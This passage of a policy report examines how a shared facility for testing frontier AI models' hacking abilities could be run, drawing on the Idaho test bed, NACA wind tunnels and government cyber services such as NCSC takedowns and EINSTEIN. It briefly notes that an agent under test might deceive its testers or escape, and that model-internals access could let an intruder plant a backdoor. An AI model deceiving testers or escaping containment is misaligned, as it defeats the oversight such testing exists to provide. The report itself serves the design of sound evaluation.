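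A confidential AI test would create the same uncertainty. A developer could truthfully announce that government experts had tested its model without saying what they had examined. The facility could prevent this by publishing the scope and date of every test, even if the findings stayed private. It could also agree on a deadline after which it would warn anyone who needed to protect themselves, as many security researchers do when they report a flaw to a software maker.

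Of the four cases, the Idaho test bed is probably closest to what an AI developer would need. Private companies let the government attack commercially valuable products, helped to choose the tests and received the results first. The arrangement would suit a developer that wanted government hackers to test the servers protecting its model weights, or the safeguards that stop its model from giving dangerous answers.

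The Idaho laboratory's work is a weaker guide to testing what an AI agent can do. The laboratory tested control systems as targets of attack, whereas an agent on a cyber range is the attacker and might try to deceive its testers or escape. A facility for testing agents would need the same kind of relationship with companies that the Idaho laboratory had, but much stronger containment.

Siemens sold its software to many customers, so one more copy in a government laboratory added little risk of theft. Because a frontier model's weights are so valuable, a second copy would add much more risk, and developers might refuse to send one to the laboratory. They might instead let government testers work through an interface or at the company's own site.

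Tests of AI models would also have to be shorter. The Siemens test lasted 12 weeks, longer than the time between AISI's results for the two OpenAI models. A long test would still make sense for a developer's buildings, servers and security procedures, which change more slowly than its models.

### Wind tunnels and the Brewster fighter

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, ran wind tunnels at its Langley laboratory in Virginia, including the Full-Scale Tunnel, which could hold a whole aircraft. Aircraft makers could test scale models in small tunnels, but these models leave out many of the gaps, rough joints and badly placed parts that slow down a real aircraft.

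In April 1938 the US Navy's new fighter, the Brewster XF2A Buffalo, was already starting to come off the production line but reached only 250 miles per hour. The Navy quickly arranged for NACA to test it in the Full-Scale Tunnel, according to a NASA exhibit on Google Arts & Culture.

To find out how much drag, or air resistance, each part of the aircraft caused, the engineers used a method that became known as drag cleanup. In this method, engineers cover or remove the parts that stick out, seal the gaps and measure the drag of the smooth aircraft. They then restore the parts one at a time, measuring again after each. Each increase shows how much drag that part adds, so the engineers can recommend changes to the parts that add the most.

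A simple formula connects drag to speed. Drag grows with the square of an aircraft's speed, and the engine power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. With the same engine at the same height, the new top speed is therefore

new speed = old speed × (old drag coefficient / new drag coefficient)^(1/3)

The drag coefficient measures how much a shape resists the air, whatever its speed. If cleanup had reduced the Brewster's coefficient by a quarter, for example, its top speed would have risen by 10%, from 250 to 275 miles per hour.

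The formula also explains a well-known result for another fighter, the Bell P-39 Airacobra. Changes that NACA identified reduced its drag coefficient by about 35%. Dividing 1 by 0.65 and taking the cube root gives 1.154, which would raise a speed of 340 miles per hour to 392. Defense Media Network gives the same figures in its account of the tests and calls the increase a prediction. NACA measured the drag, but the predicted speed depended on the manufacturer making every change and on nothing else about the aircraft getting worse.

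The military's demand for the tests is further evidence that they worked. The Brewster results were so useful that the Army and Navy sent most of their wartime prototypes and production aircraft to Langley for similar tests, according to a NASA caption in DVIDS's *Brewster Buffalo in Full Scale Wind Tunnel* (2009). NASA (1995) called drag cleanup NACA's most important wartime work. NASA has an interest in praising its predecessor, but the armed forces had little reason to keep sending scarce aircraft to a laboratory that did not help them.

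NACA also learned from seeing many designs, and its engineers summarised the results for 23 aircraft configurations in reports so that later designers could avoid mistakes others had made. A private laboratory working for one manufacturer could not have compared aircraft from competing manufacturers. The Idaho laboratory's reports on common flaws had the same advantage, and an AI facility could publish similar reports if developers allowed it to combine their results.

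It was easier to turn test results into better aircraft because the military was the buyer. The Navy had ordered the fighter, wanted it to fly faster and could press Brewster to make changes. A government that tests a frontier model is often one customer among millions, or not a customer at all, so it would have to rely on the developer's own interest in fixing problems found in testing, or on a law.

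AI testers could copy the method. AISI could repeat the same attack on its Zero Energy range with one defence switched off at a time, to see how much each defence contributes. Ten attempts for each of eight defences would take 80 runs. The computing would cost about $13,000, based on the $168 that a typical successful run cost with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The results would be harder to interpret than drag measurements. Air flows around a wing the same way every time, and the drag of separate parts roughly adds up. An agent changes its plan when it meets an obstacle, so removing one defence may make no difference if the agent already has another way in. A newer model may also defeat a defence that stopped every earlier one, and testers would then have to repeat the measurements.

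## Do free government cybersecurity services reduce harm?

Britain and the United States already give thousands of councils, schools and companies free protection against hackers. These services work on live systems every day, unlike a cyber range or a wind tunnel, and their operators often publish results. The results show fairly clearly that some services remove threats quickly. It is much harder to tell whether users suffered less harm, because the published figures rarely compare them with similar organisations that did not use the service.

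### Active Cyber Defence in Britain

In 2016 the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, launched Active Cyber Defence, a programme that deals with common attacks affecting many people. The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The Third Year* describes the programme as "relatively automated" and intended to spare users the work of stopping attacks themselves.

The takedown service targets malicious websites, especially phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a tax office to collect passwords. NCSC and its contractor, Netcraft, find the sites and ask the companies hosting them to remove them. Government departments that criminals impersonate benefit without signing up. Members of the public can help by forwarding suspicious emails. NCSC (2022) counted 6.5 million such reports in a year and 62,000 scam web addresses removed, or about one removal for every 105 reports.

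NCSC's protective domain-name service, like the filter the NSA offers defence contractors, blocks lookups of internet addresses that attackers use. It covered more than 13,000 schools in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*. After a technician changes a setting once, the service needs little attention from the school.

Another service, Mail Check, helped organisations stop criminals from faking their email addresses. Anyone can put a false sender address on an email. But the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and ask other mail systems to reject mail from any others. Mail Check examined these public settings and reported mistakes to the owner. Correct settings protect everyone whose mail provider obeys them, although a criminal can still register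 a similar-looking domain.

Organisations register their internet addresses and domains with NCSC's Early Warning service. NCSC checks these against feeds of malicious activity and newly discovered weaknesses, and emails the organisation when it finds a match. Some of the feeds are not available elsewhere, according to Jerroms' *Could Early Warning from NCSC Help Your Defences Against Cyber Threats?* (2026). In 2025, HSToday reported 13,178 enrolled organisations and 316,343 alerts, an average of 24 each. These totals don't measure how many alerts were correct or led someone to fix a problem.

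### How long phishing sites stay online

The sharpest change came in the takedown service's first year. The median time that phishing sites on British servers stayed online fell from 26 hours to three, according to Graham Cluley's *One year later, the UK’s Active Cyber Defence is seeing good results*. Holyrood's *National Cyber Security Centre programme prevents millions of cyber attacks* reported that the average for sites impersonating British government bodies fell from 42 hours to 10.

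Later figures, shown in the table, measure different things, so they do not form a single series. They come from NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 5th Year*, ITPro's *NCSC neutralizes fewer cyber crime campaigns for first time in six years*, HSToday, and Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026).

| Period | What the figure covers | Time online |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2021 | Campaigns with a British government theme | Median fell from 19 hours to 14 |
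| 2021 to 2022 | Phishing attacks in general | Median fell from 10 hours to 7 |
| 2025 | Phishing campaigns | Half removed within one hour |
| 2026 | Phishing web addresses | More than half removed within one hour |

The drop from 26 hours to three in the first year is good evidence that the service removed sites faster, because NCSC acted directly on what it measured and the drop is large for a background trend. Figures from a country without a takedown service would strengthen this evidence.

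The effect on victims is less certain. If a phishing site stole passwords at a steady rate, taking it down after three hours instead of 26 would prevent 88% of the thefts. But people often open an email soon after it arrives, so many victims may lose their passwords in the first few hours. Criminals can also put up another site.

NCSC's best-known result is a fall in the UK's share of the world's phishing sites. Holyrood reported that the share fell from 5.3% in June 2016 to 3.1% in November 2017, and ITPro's *NCSC blocked over 600 cyber attacks against UK businesses in 2019* put it at 2% by August 2019. It was still 2% in 2022, and Netcraft put it at 1–2% in 2026. Most of the fall therefore came in the first three years, and the share has changed little since then, despite much faster takedowns.

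This share covers sites hosted in Britain, wherever their victims live. A criminal who moves a site to a foreign server lowers the UK's share but can still deceive British people. The share can also fall much faster than the number of sites. If phishing doubled worldwide while the UK's share fell from 5% to 2%, Britain would host only 20% fewer sites than before, and other countries would host more than twice as many. The figures suggest that Britain became a worse place for criminals to host phishing, but they don't show that phishing fell worldwide.

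NCSC's director warned after the first year that criminals would change their tactics, according to ITPro's *NCSC blocks millions of cyber attacks launched against UK*. Takedowns of cryptocurrency investment scams peaked in January 2021 and then fell steadily. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year* describes attackers concentrating on areas where they could get a better return. Making one kind of fraud less profitable still helps if the alternatives earn criminals less, but NCSC would have to count the replacement attacks to know the net benefit.

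Meanwhile, NCSC recorded 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). In RUSI's *Joseph Jarnecki Responds to National Cyber Security Centre’s Annual Review*, Jarnecki warned that the threat was growing faster than Britain's defences. The rise in serious incidents shows that takedown counts are a poor guide to a country's overall security. Active Cyber Defence may still have worked, because it mainly targets common attacks and the total might have been higher without it.

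Comparing users with non-users can also mislead. NCSC (2024) reported that businesses using Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic protections, were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. These businesses chose to join, like the companies at the Idaho test bed, so some of that difference would probably exist without the scheme.

### Free scanning by CISA

CISA scans participating organisations' internet-facing systems for known flaws and unsafe settings. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations had enrolled by the end of August 2024, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. Over the same period, the average time enrolled organisations took to repair flaws fell from 60 days to 30. *CISA sees vulnerability remediation progress* (2023), a summary of CISA's figures by the security company Barracuda, reports that new members reduced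 their exposure by an average of 20% in their first three months.

The two average repair times cover different groups, because many organisations joined between the measurements. New members with better security could have lowered the average without any organisation improving. But if each organisation counted equally and few left, new members alone could not have halved it. The original members still made up slightly more than half of the total, so if they had kept taking 60 days, the average would have stayed above 30 even if every new member had repaired its flaws instantly.

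The original members therefore probably became faster, but something other than the scans may have caused this. Members may have used CISA's public catalogue of flaws that attackers are exploiting, or enrolled after a scare, when they were about to fix their systems anyway. The 20% reduction among new members may also have had other causes. Neither result shows whether the free help created moral hazard by leading members to cut their own security budgets.

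CISA could get much better evidence by inviting a randomly chosen half of a group of similar organisations to enrol first. Weaknesses in internet-facing systems are visible from outside, so a scanning company could measure the repair times of both halves without entering anyone's network.

### The NSA's services for defence contractors

The NSA set up its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 and says more than 1,000 partners had signed up for its free services by May 2024. Direct take-up was still low, since the American defence supply chain contains tens of thousands of companies, but the partners include large service providers whose customers can also benefit.

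Companies qualify if they have an active Pentagon contract or access to the Pentagon's non-public information. After confirming their eligibility and signing an agreement, they can use threat intelligence, automated penetration testing, a domain-name filter and scans of their internet-facing systems. One user quoted in NSA's *DIB Services* (2024) configured its firewall for the services within fifteen minutes. Non-disclosure agreements protect all the partnerships, according to the Alabama Small Business Development Center Network's *NSA Cybersecurity* (2026).

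The filter uses threat indicators that contractors cannot buy. An NSA official quoted by CyberSheath said that every week the agency adds non-public indicators from its own intelligence work to a commercial blocklist from its contractor, Akamai.

Security Magazine reported that in a pilot, the filter examined more than 4 billion lookups and blocked over 13 million (roughly one in 300). The number of attacks it prevented could be much lower, because an infected computer may repeat the same lookup thousands of times. The NSA could measure the filter's value better by counting the blocks that required its secret indicators and checking how often they led a company to find an intruder.

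### The gaps in EINSTEIN

The US Department of Homeland Security used EINSTEIN, formally the National Cybersecurity Protection System, to monitor internet traffic entering and leaving civilian federal agencies. EINSTEIN checked the traffic for signatures, or patterns taken from known attacks. GAO's *Information Security* (2016) compared those signatures with 489 vulnerabilities published in 2014 in five common programs (Adobe Acrobat, Flash, Internet Explorer, Java and Microsoft Office). The signatures provided some coverage for only 29, about 6%.

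GAO found that EINSTEIN did not cover 94% of the flaws on a test list. That does not mean it missed 94% of attacks, because attackers use some flaws far more than others, and many never use most of the flaws on such a list. Coverage was much better for 12 advanced persistent threats (skilled and well-funded attackers). It was reasonable for eight and partial for four. GAO tested the system directly against a list that DHS had not chosen, so its finding about coverage does not depend on which agencies took part.

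DHS officials replied that EINSTEIN was meant mainly to stop foreign states, which often use flaws nobody else knows about, rather than to detect every known flaw. A system that recognises only known patterns is badly suited to that purpose, and the officials acknowledged that they could not identify previously unknown flaws until someone announced them. DHS Secretary Jeh Johnson pointed out in FCW's *GAO report highlights Einstein shortcomings* (2016) that the newest version could use classified information, which commercial products could not. But most of the detection signatures were available in commercial products.

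DHS officials also accepted that many agencies' own detection systems probably had more signatures than EINSTEIN. Agencies without good tools of their own relied on EINSTEIN more. Its software required DHS to use the same signatures everywhere, which made it difficult to serve both groups. A small agency might need a signature for longer than a large agency that already had it in its own system.

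Warnings did not always reach the people who needed them. DHS believed it had sent 74 EINSTEIN-related notifications to five agencies in fiscal year 2014, but the agencies had no record of receiving 18 of them. They said 31 of the 56 they acknowledged receiving were timely and useful. Others were late, were false alarms or were unrelated to the system.

DHS measured how much traffic it monitored (88.5%) and how quickly it notified agencies (18 minutes on average). But GAO concluded that DHS was "unable to describe the value provided by NCPS", the National Cybersecurity Protection System. These findings are ten years old, but the National Cyber Range's budget measures had the same weakness.

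### MS-ISAC after the federal money ended

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is an information-sharing body for American state and local governments that also helps members respond to incidents. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it, and federal support began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported that the federal government announced a $10 million cut in March 2025 and that the last federal money ran out at the end of September. The government said MS-ISAC duplicated other federal programmes, according to Industry Insider's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*.

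MS-ISAC then began charging for membership. It had 18,574 members on the day the funding ended and 5,618 about eight months later, a 70% drop, according to Cybersecurity Dive. All 56 states and territories had been members, and 23 remained. The $10 million cut came to about $540 per original member.

This is strong evidence that the loss of funding, and the fees that followed, caused most of the departures. The price rose for nearly everyone at once, and no other change in those months seems large enough to explain the loss of almost 13,000 members. But we can't tell from the departures alone how useful the service was. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, which also affected nearly 500 local bodies, while Kentucky left because it decided that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment".

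Some states paid on behalf of their towns and schools. Eleven had committed to statewide memberships by February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and the number later rose to 15. Even when a service is free, staff at each town or school still have to enrol and use it. Texas's purchase made more than 6,000 public bodies eligible, but all 15 states together had added only 2,895 organisations when Cybersecurity Dive counted them.

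The Center for Internet Security cut staff and replaced personal welcome sessions for the remaining members with a self-guided tour of its website. It still received data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. Its review, *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, found that the funding cuts had little overall effect on its threat intelligence. The center has an interest in reassuring paying members, but the small fall in data supports its view. However, thousands of organisations had neither paid nor cancelled, and the center was still removing them in mid-2026, so the data could shrink further.

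The membership figures also don't show whether attackers did more damage after so many towns left. Researchers could compare towns in states that bought memberships with similar towns elsewhere, but states that pay for MS-ISAC may also spend more on other cybersecurity.

### Why organisations use these services

Much of the take-up is probably due to how little effort these services require. NCSC's takedown service protects departments without their having to do anything, and Early Warning users only have to register and read the emails. EINSTEIN took more work, because agencies had to route their traffic through its sensors. When GAO reviewed EINSTEIN, only five of the 23 agencies required to use its detection service were also receiving its blocking service.

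Automation lets one small team help many users. Netcraft carried out 1.2 million takedowns for NCSC in a year, which would be impossible if staff had to discuss each one with the victim. Automation also keeps the cost of an extra user low, so the operator has less reason to turn small organisations away.

Trust may matter too. NCSC, CISA's scanning team and the NSA's centre don't fine users for the weaknesses they find, so organisations have less to fear from asking for help. This is plausible, but the results can't confirm it, because none of these services has a close equivalent run by an agency that punishes its users.

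None of these features guarantees that a service works. EINSTEIN was automated and came from a department whose role was to help, yet it had large gaps. An advantage of the takedown service is that its operators can check whether a site has disappeared. DHS often did not ask agencies whether an EINSTEIN notification had been useful, and agencies did not always answer when asked.

A government also has to notice when a service is no longer needed. NCSC decided to retire Mail Check and its website scanner, Web Check, by 31 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025). NCSC's *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* commits the agency to supplying only what the market cannot, and to handing over most successful new services within three years.

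### Small councils, parts suppliers and frontier developers

A small local council has few security staff and often faces criminals who exploit known flaws. A free scan can find a weakness that the council's staff would have missed. Many small AI companies and university groups are in a similar position.

Frontier developers already have scanners and staff to act on the results. They are more like the large federal agencies that gained little from EINSTEIN because those agencies had better systems of their own. Frontier developers would probably benefit more from the secret indicators in the NSA's filter than from another scan.

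Repair times also matter differently for councils and AI developers. If thousands of councils halve their repair times, criminals who search the internet for easy targets will find fewer of them. A foreign intelligence agency that wants one company's model weights may exploit a new flaw within days, so repairing it in 30 days instead of 60 might not help at all. A developer also cannot take back a stolen model, whereas a council can restore its files from a backup after an attack.

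The NSA's services help parts suppliers meet some of the Pentagon's security requirements for contractors, which gives suppliers another reason to accept them. An AI developer without a defence contract lacks that incentive.

There are too few frontier developers for a useful randomized trial, and successful thefts may be rare or go unnoticed. An agency that offers these developers a security service would therefore have to test it directly. If the service provides warnings, for example, a red team could carry out similar attacks with and without them, with a developer's consent, and measure how far it got before the developer's staff stopped it.

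## Who should own, run and pay for a shared facility?

A shared facility for testing AI models would have to hire people who could earn several times as much at the companies it serves. It would also have to keep those companies' secrets, start work quickly and stay open after the next election. No single arrangement does all of this well. The best compromise is probably for a government to own the facility and pay an independent nonprofit to run it, while officials still make the decisions that need legal authority.

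### Five possible owners and operators

| Arrangement | Expertise and pay | Independence from developers | Speed | Legal powers | Survival after an election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Civil service pay limits | Strong | Existing staff can start at once, but hiring is slow | Whatever the law grants | Weak, unless a law establishes it |
| Government-owned site run by a contractor | More freedom over pay | Strong if the contract limits outside work | Quick at an existing laboratory, slow at a new site | The government keeps them | Fairly strong |
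| FFRDC | More freedom over pay | Strong | Months at an existing center, 12 to 18 months for a new one | None of its own | Fairly strong while funding lasts |
| Industry consortium | Can match industry pay | Weak | Quick once rivals agree | None | Elections matter little, but members can leave |
| Allied or international body | Can recruit in several countries | Strong | Years | Whatever its members grant | Strong once a treaty exists |

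A government agency can receive classified information, and lawmakers can give it power to inspect or fine companies. Its main weakness is low pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most US government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that faster hiring rules would not close this gap, and that a credible agency has to recruit from the frontier laboratories. The agency therefore needs rules to stop staff from judging a former employer or one they hope to join.

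Political changes can also disrupt agencies. Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, wanted NIST to run a testbed for AI systems that federal agencies buy, partly because it already managed testbeds for other technologies. But NIST's experience has not kept CAISI, its AI center, stable. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office. A president would have more difficulty abolishing an agency that Congress had established by law.

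Under the second arrangement, the government owns the site and a contractor employs the staff. For example, the Department of Energy owns two large X-ray facilities at the SLAC laboratory in California, and Stanford University operates them, according to SLAC's *DOE Non-Proprietary User Agreement Required to Access National User Facilities* (2022). Lockheed Martin ran the National Cyber Range on similar terms. This arrangement lets the government replace a poor operator and keep the equipment. A commercial operator of an AI facility might want to sell services to developers, so the contract would have to restrict that.

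An FFRDC already works under such restrictions. The term describes an operator's relationship with its government sponsor, regardless of who owns the buildings, so the two arrangements overlap. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is an FFRDC on a government site. The Federation of American Scientists, an American policy nonprofit, wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new one for AI. A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full-sized version, the proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

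Setting up a new center takes time. The government first gave notice of its National Cybersecurity FFRDC in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later. FFRDCs can also drift beyond their original purpose, and agencies have renewed contracts without properly considering alternatives. When the Energy Department tightened its oversight, critics complained of micromanagement.

An industry consortium could pay market salaries and would already understand the models. But its members would own the body that tested them, and they could cut its budget after an unwelcome result. The consortium would also lack classified information unless a government shared it. It could still develop common software and ordinary test networks, because that work does not require anyone to rely on its judgment of a member's model.

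An international body might be more acceptable to countries that do not trust an American or British facility. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could grow out of the existing network of government AI institutes. It also proposes a partnership between the US, its allies and companies, which would start with a pilot project, though its main purpose would be to train frontier models in secure facilities. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. Developers need somewhere to test sooner than that, but allied governments could begin by accepting each other's results.

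### The NSA's double role

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write the classified benchmarks for the government's voluntary hacking tests, and its director decides which models cross the threshold. Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticised this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) because no outside expert can catch a mistake.

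The full memo, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), describes two possible errors. The NSA might designate a harmless model, delaying its release for no benefit, or pass a dangerous one, which would reach the public without the safeguards it needed. Developers may also be reluctant to volunteer because they can't see the benchmarks or check that the NSA applies them equally to their competitors.

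Liu's remedy is to have FFRDCs do the testing, in five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA write the benchmarks, as they do now.
2. When a developer volunteers a model, the Pentagon assigns the test to an FFRDC, and the developer gives the center access directly.
3. The FFRDC tests the model in an isolated environment and preserves the logs.
4. The FFRDC reports whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short of it or gives an undetermined result.
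5. The NSA's director uses the report to make the final decision.

The federal government already buys cloud computing through a similar process, in which accredited assessors test a service's security and an official decides whether to accept the risk. Liu names four federally funded research and development centers that could do the AI tests. They are run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money.

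The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million for each year after. It projects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, which works out to very roughly $1.5 million per evaluation at the later budgets. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the 6,053 a year that Congress allows the Pentagon to buy from its FFRDCs.

Liu concedes that coordination between agencies would take extra time but does not estimate how much. Even a short delay could matter, because the government has each model for at most 30 days, or about 21 working days. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. If passing a model from the Pentagon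 to an FFRDC and returning the report to the NSA took a week, only about 16 working days would remain for testing. The Pentagon could save time by signing the contracts and preparing the test network before any model arrived.

The remedy would make the testers independent of developers, but only partly independent of the NSA. The NSA would still help write the benchmarks and make the final decision, and it sponsors one of the four centers, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An FFRDC could catch errors in how a test was run, but it would have little power to correct a badly chosen threshold. Its report would be classified, so developers and the public could not check the decision. A second group of cleared experts, who had no part in writing the benchmarks, could review the thresholds.

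The government could also do the testing at CAISI. Liu rejects this because CAISI has too little money to work at the required speed and is not a national security agency. Khan is more favourable to testing by government staff, arguing that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them directly and might do so faster than a new network of certified private firms. The two positions are still close, because Khan mainly worries about assessors that depend on developers' fees, and an FFRDC does not depend on them. If Congress gave CAISI enough money and authority, adding an FFRDC would be harder to justify.

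### What six developers would save by sharing

An invented example shows how much sharing could save. Six developers each run five test campaigns a year at $2 million per campaign, and a range costs $40 million to build. If every developer builds its own range, together they spend $240 million on construction and $60 million a year on campaigns.

One shared range would need another $25 million to separate the tenants, but the total would still fall to $125 million. However, if one range can handle only 20 campaigns a year, the developers need two ranges, each with tenant separation.

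| Arrangement | Ranges and separation | 30 campaigns | Total | Average per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate ranges | $240 million | $60 million | $300 million | $10 million |
| One shared range | $65 million | $60 million | $125 million | $4.2 million |
| Two shared ranges | $130 million | $60 million | $190 million | $6.3 million |

The two-range figure is more realistic because developers need somewhere to test if an incident closes the first range. Sharing two ranges still saves $110 million, or 37%. Separation would have to cost $80 million per range, more than three times the assumed figure, to eliminate that saving. Even for two developers, one shared range with separation costs $65 million, against $80 million for private ranges.

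The saving comes from sharing, so a private supplier that sold the same ranges to all six developers could achieve it too. The saving is only on construction, so in a year when nobody needed a new range, every arrangement in the example would cost the same $60 million. But because frontier models master test networks quickly, operators would have to replace the networks often, and the saving would recur each time.

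### Ways to pay

Annual appropriations from a legislature would let a facility admit users who cannot pay and keep it from depending on developers, but lawmakers can cut the money at any time. Khan estimates that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its 2026 budget. Even with that much money, Khan expects expert salaries and classified computing to be the main constraints, since running a finished model is comparatively cheap.

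User fees make developers consider whether a test is worth its cost, and they reduce the risk that free help will replace a company's own spending. But high fees could discourage useful tests. In the example with two shared ranges, a developer would pay $6.3 million per campaign if fees had to cover all costs. It might skip a test worth $3 million to the company and much more to the public, even though running one more campaign would cost only $2 million. Governments could avoid this by paying for the ranges and charging developers only the cost of running each campaign.

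A levy would require every developer above a certain size to contribute, whether or not it used the facility. A company that had already paid would have more reason to test its models, and it could not withdraw its money after a bad result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. An AI levy would need a new law that defined a frontier developer and set the basis for the charge, such as revenue or computing power.

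Membership dues are easier to introduce because they are voluntary, but this also makes them unreliable. Six members sharing the $130 million cost of two ranges would pay about $22 million each. If two left, the other four would have to pay $32.5 million each and might leave too. As MS-ISAC found, members can leave quickly when a free service starts charging.

Philanthropy could pay for fellowships or academic projects. The Federation of American Scientists discusses a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress would authorise to raise private money for NIST's work, but does not expect the foundation to support technical work on the scale the Commerce Department needs. Donors with investments in AI companies would have to disclose those investments and stay out of decisions about tests.

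A combination of funding sources seems best. Appropriations could pay for building the ranges and for small users' access, and fees could cover large developers' testing campaigns. If lawmakers later agreed to a levy, it could replace most of the public money.

### The Energy Department's rule

The US Department of Energy already shares expensive scientific equipment with outside researchers. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they pay no user fee if they intend to publish their results, but pay the full cost if they want to keep them private. The facilities are open to users of any nationality or institution, allocate time by the merit of the proposed work, and must not compete with an available private service.

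The full cost includes overheads. The U.S. Code also requires the department to add an administrative charge of up to 3% when it works for outside organisations, though it can waive the charge for small businesses, universities and nonprofits. The waiver would save an AI start-up at most $190,000 on a $6.3 million campaign, so small developers would still need a separate subsidy.

The Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories* says that private users who pay keep the rights to new inventions and, with limited exceptions, their technical data. Users who publish have less control, because the government keeps a free licence to use their data and inventions for research.

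For AI testing, the rule would work well at either extreme. A university group studying a model that is already public could use a range for free and publish its methods and scores. A developer testing an unreleased model could pay and keep the results confidential. The rule would need changes in between:

- A developer could publish late, after releasing the model and fixing the flaws the test found, and still receive a discount.
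- Publication would cover the test's design and scores, but leave out details that would help someone repeat a dangerous attack.
- Tests for severe risks could cost less than tests that mainly improve a product, because the public gains more from them.

The ban on competing with private services would also limit what the facility offered. Companies such as Irregular and SpecterOps already sell ordinary cyber ranges, so a public facility would have to focus on classified tests, strongly sealed environments and users those companies do not serve.

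Staffing would also be difficult. Berkeley Lab's staff do not take part in private users' research, although users pay for the staff time needed to set up and oversee their projects. This protects confidentiality, but most customers of the National Cyber Range wanted its staff to design and run their tests. An AI facility would need a team that could help paying developers under strict confidentiality.

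An AI facility would probably have a different mix of users too. Nearly all projects at the Molecular Foundry, Berkeley Lab's nanoscience facility, are non-proprietary, meaning researchers can publish everything. Frontier developers would want to keep most tests of unreleased models private, so the paid service could make up most of an AI facility's work.

### Who may use the facility

The facility should publish its entry requirements before it chooses its first users. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative never did so, and large technology and security companies dominated its first group of members. CISA's advisers later told it to explain how others could join, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An AI facility could ask each applicant for a test plan, a description of the model and evidence that its systems are secure enough not to endanger other users. It could also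 reserve some capacity for small developers and academics, who would otherwise lose out to companies with more urgent or better-funded projects.

Foreign developers should qualify for ordinary tests because a dangerous model can hurt people far from the country that produced it. The Energy Department's facilities set a precedent for foreign access, and AISI and CAISI have already tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. But a foreign company could use the facility to learn how a government tests for attacks, so classified ranges should remain closed to everyone except trusted allies. Sanctions and export rules might exclude some companies altogether.

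Developers that plan to publish their weights should qualify too. Theft matters less to them, but they cannot withdraw a model after release, which makes testing before release more valuable. Other people will also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) and remove its safeguards, so Charnock and colleagues consider it especially useful to let evaluators fine-tune such models too.

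### How much of a model testers may see

A developer that runs its own test already has full access to its model. Access becomes an issue when the facility's staff or government experts help with the test. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, based on public information about current practice and on the EU's code.

| Level | What testers can use | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|
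| AL1 | The model's answers and written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, and basic information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each word, and details of the developer's own tests | Large increases in capability |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal calculations and detailed information about its training | Exceptional increases, or tests that decide whether to release a model |

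They recommend at least 20 working days for the first two levels and longer for AL3. Outside evaluators have often had much less time, including one week for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most cyber range tests need only AL1, because testers want to see what the agent does. Deeper access can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss, but it also exposes more secrets. For example, a model's word probabilities can help someone work out its size and design.

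*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the report of RUSI's expert taskforce, also compares the risks of different types of access. It rates permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous type, since an intruder could insert a backdoor, and permission to ask the model questions as among the least dangerous. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after a test make every type riskier.

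The RUSI framework covers private evaluators and closed models, so it is only a partial guide for a government facility or for open-weight developers. Google supported the project, and the framework's ratings rest largely on expert judgement. Its practical controls would still transfer well, including hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, session logs, staff screening and a security check on the evaluator before it receives access.

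Staff at a facility that serves several rivals could also carry knowledge from one company to another without meaning to, a risk Charnock and colleagues raise about evaluators. The operator could assign separate teams to competing developers and impose a waiting period before anyone moved between them. That would require more staff, so part of the cost of separating tenants would recur every year.

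### Who sees the results

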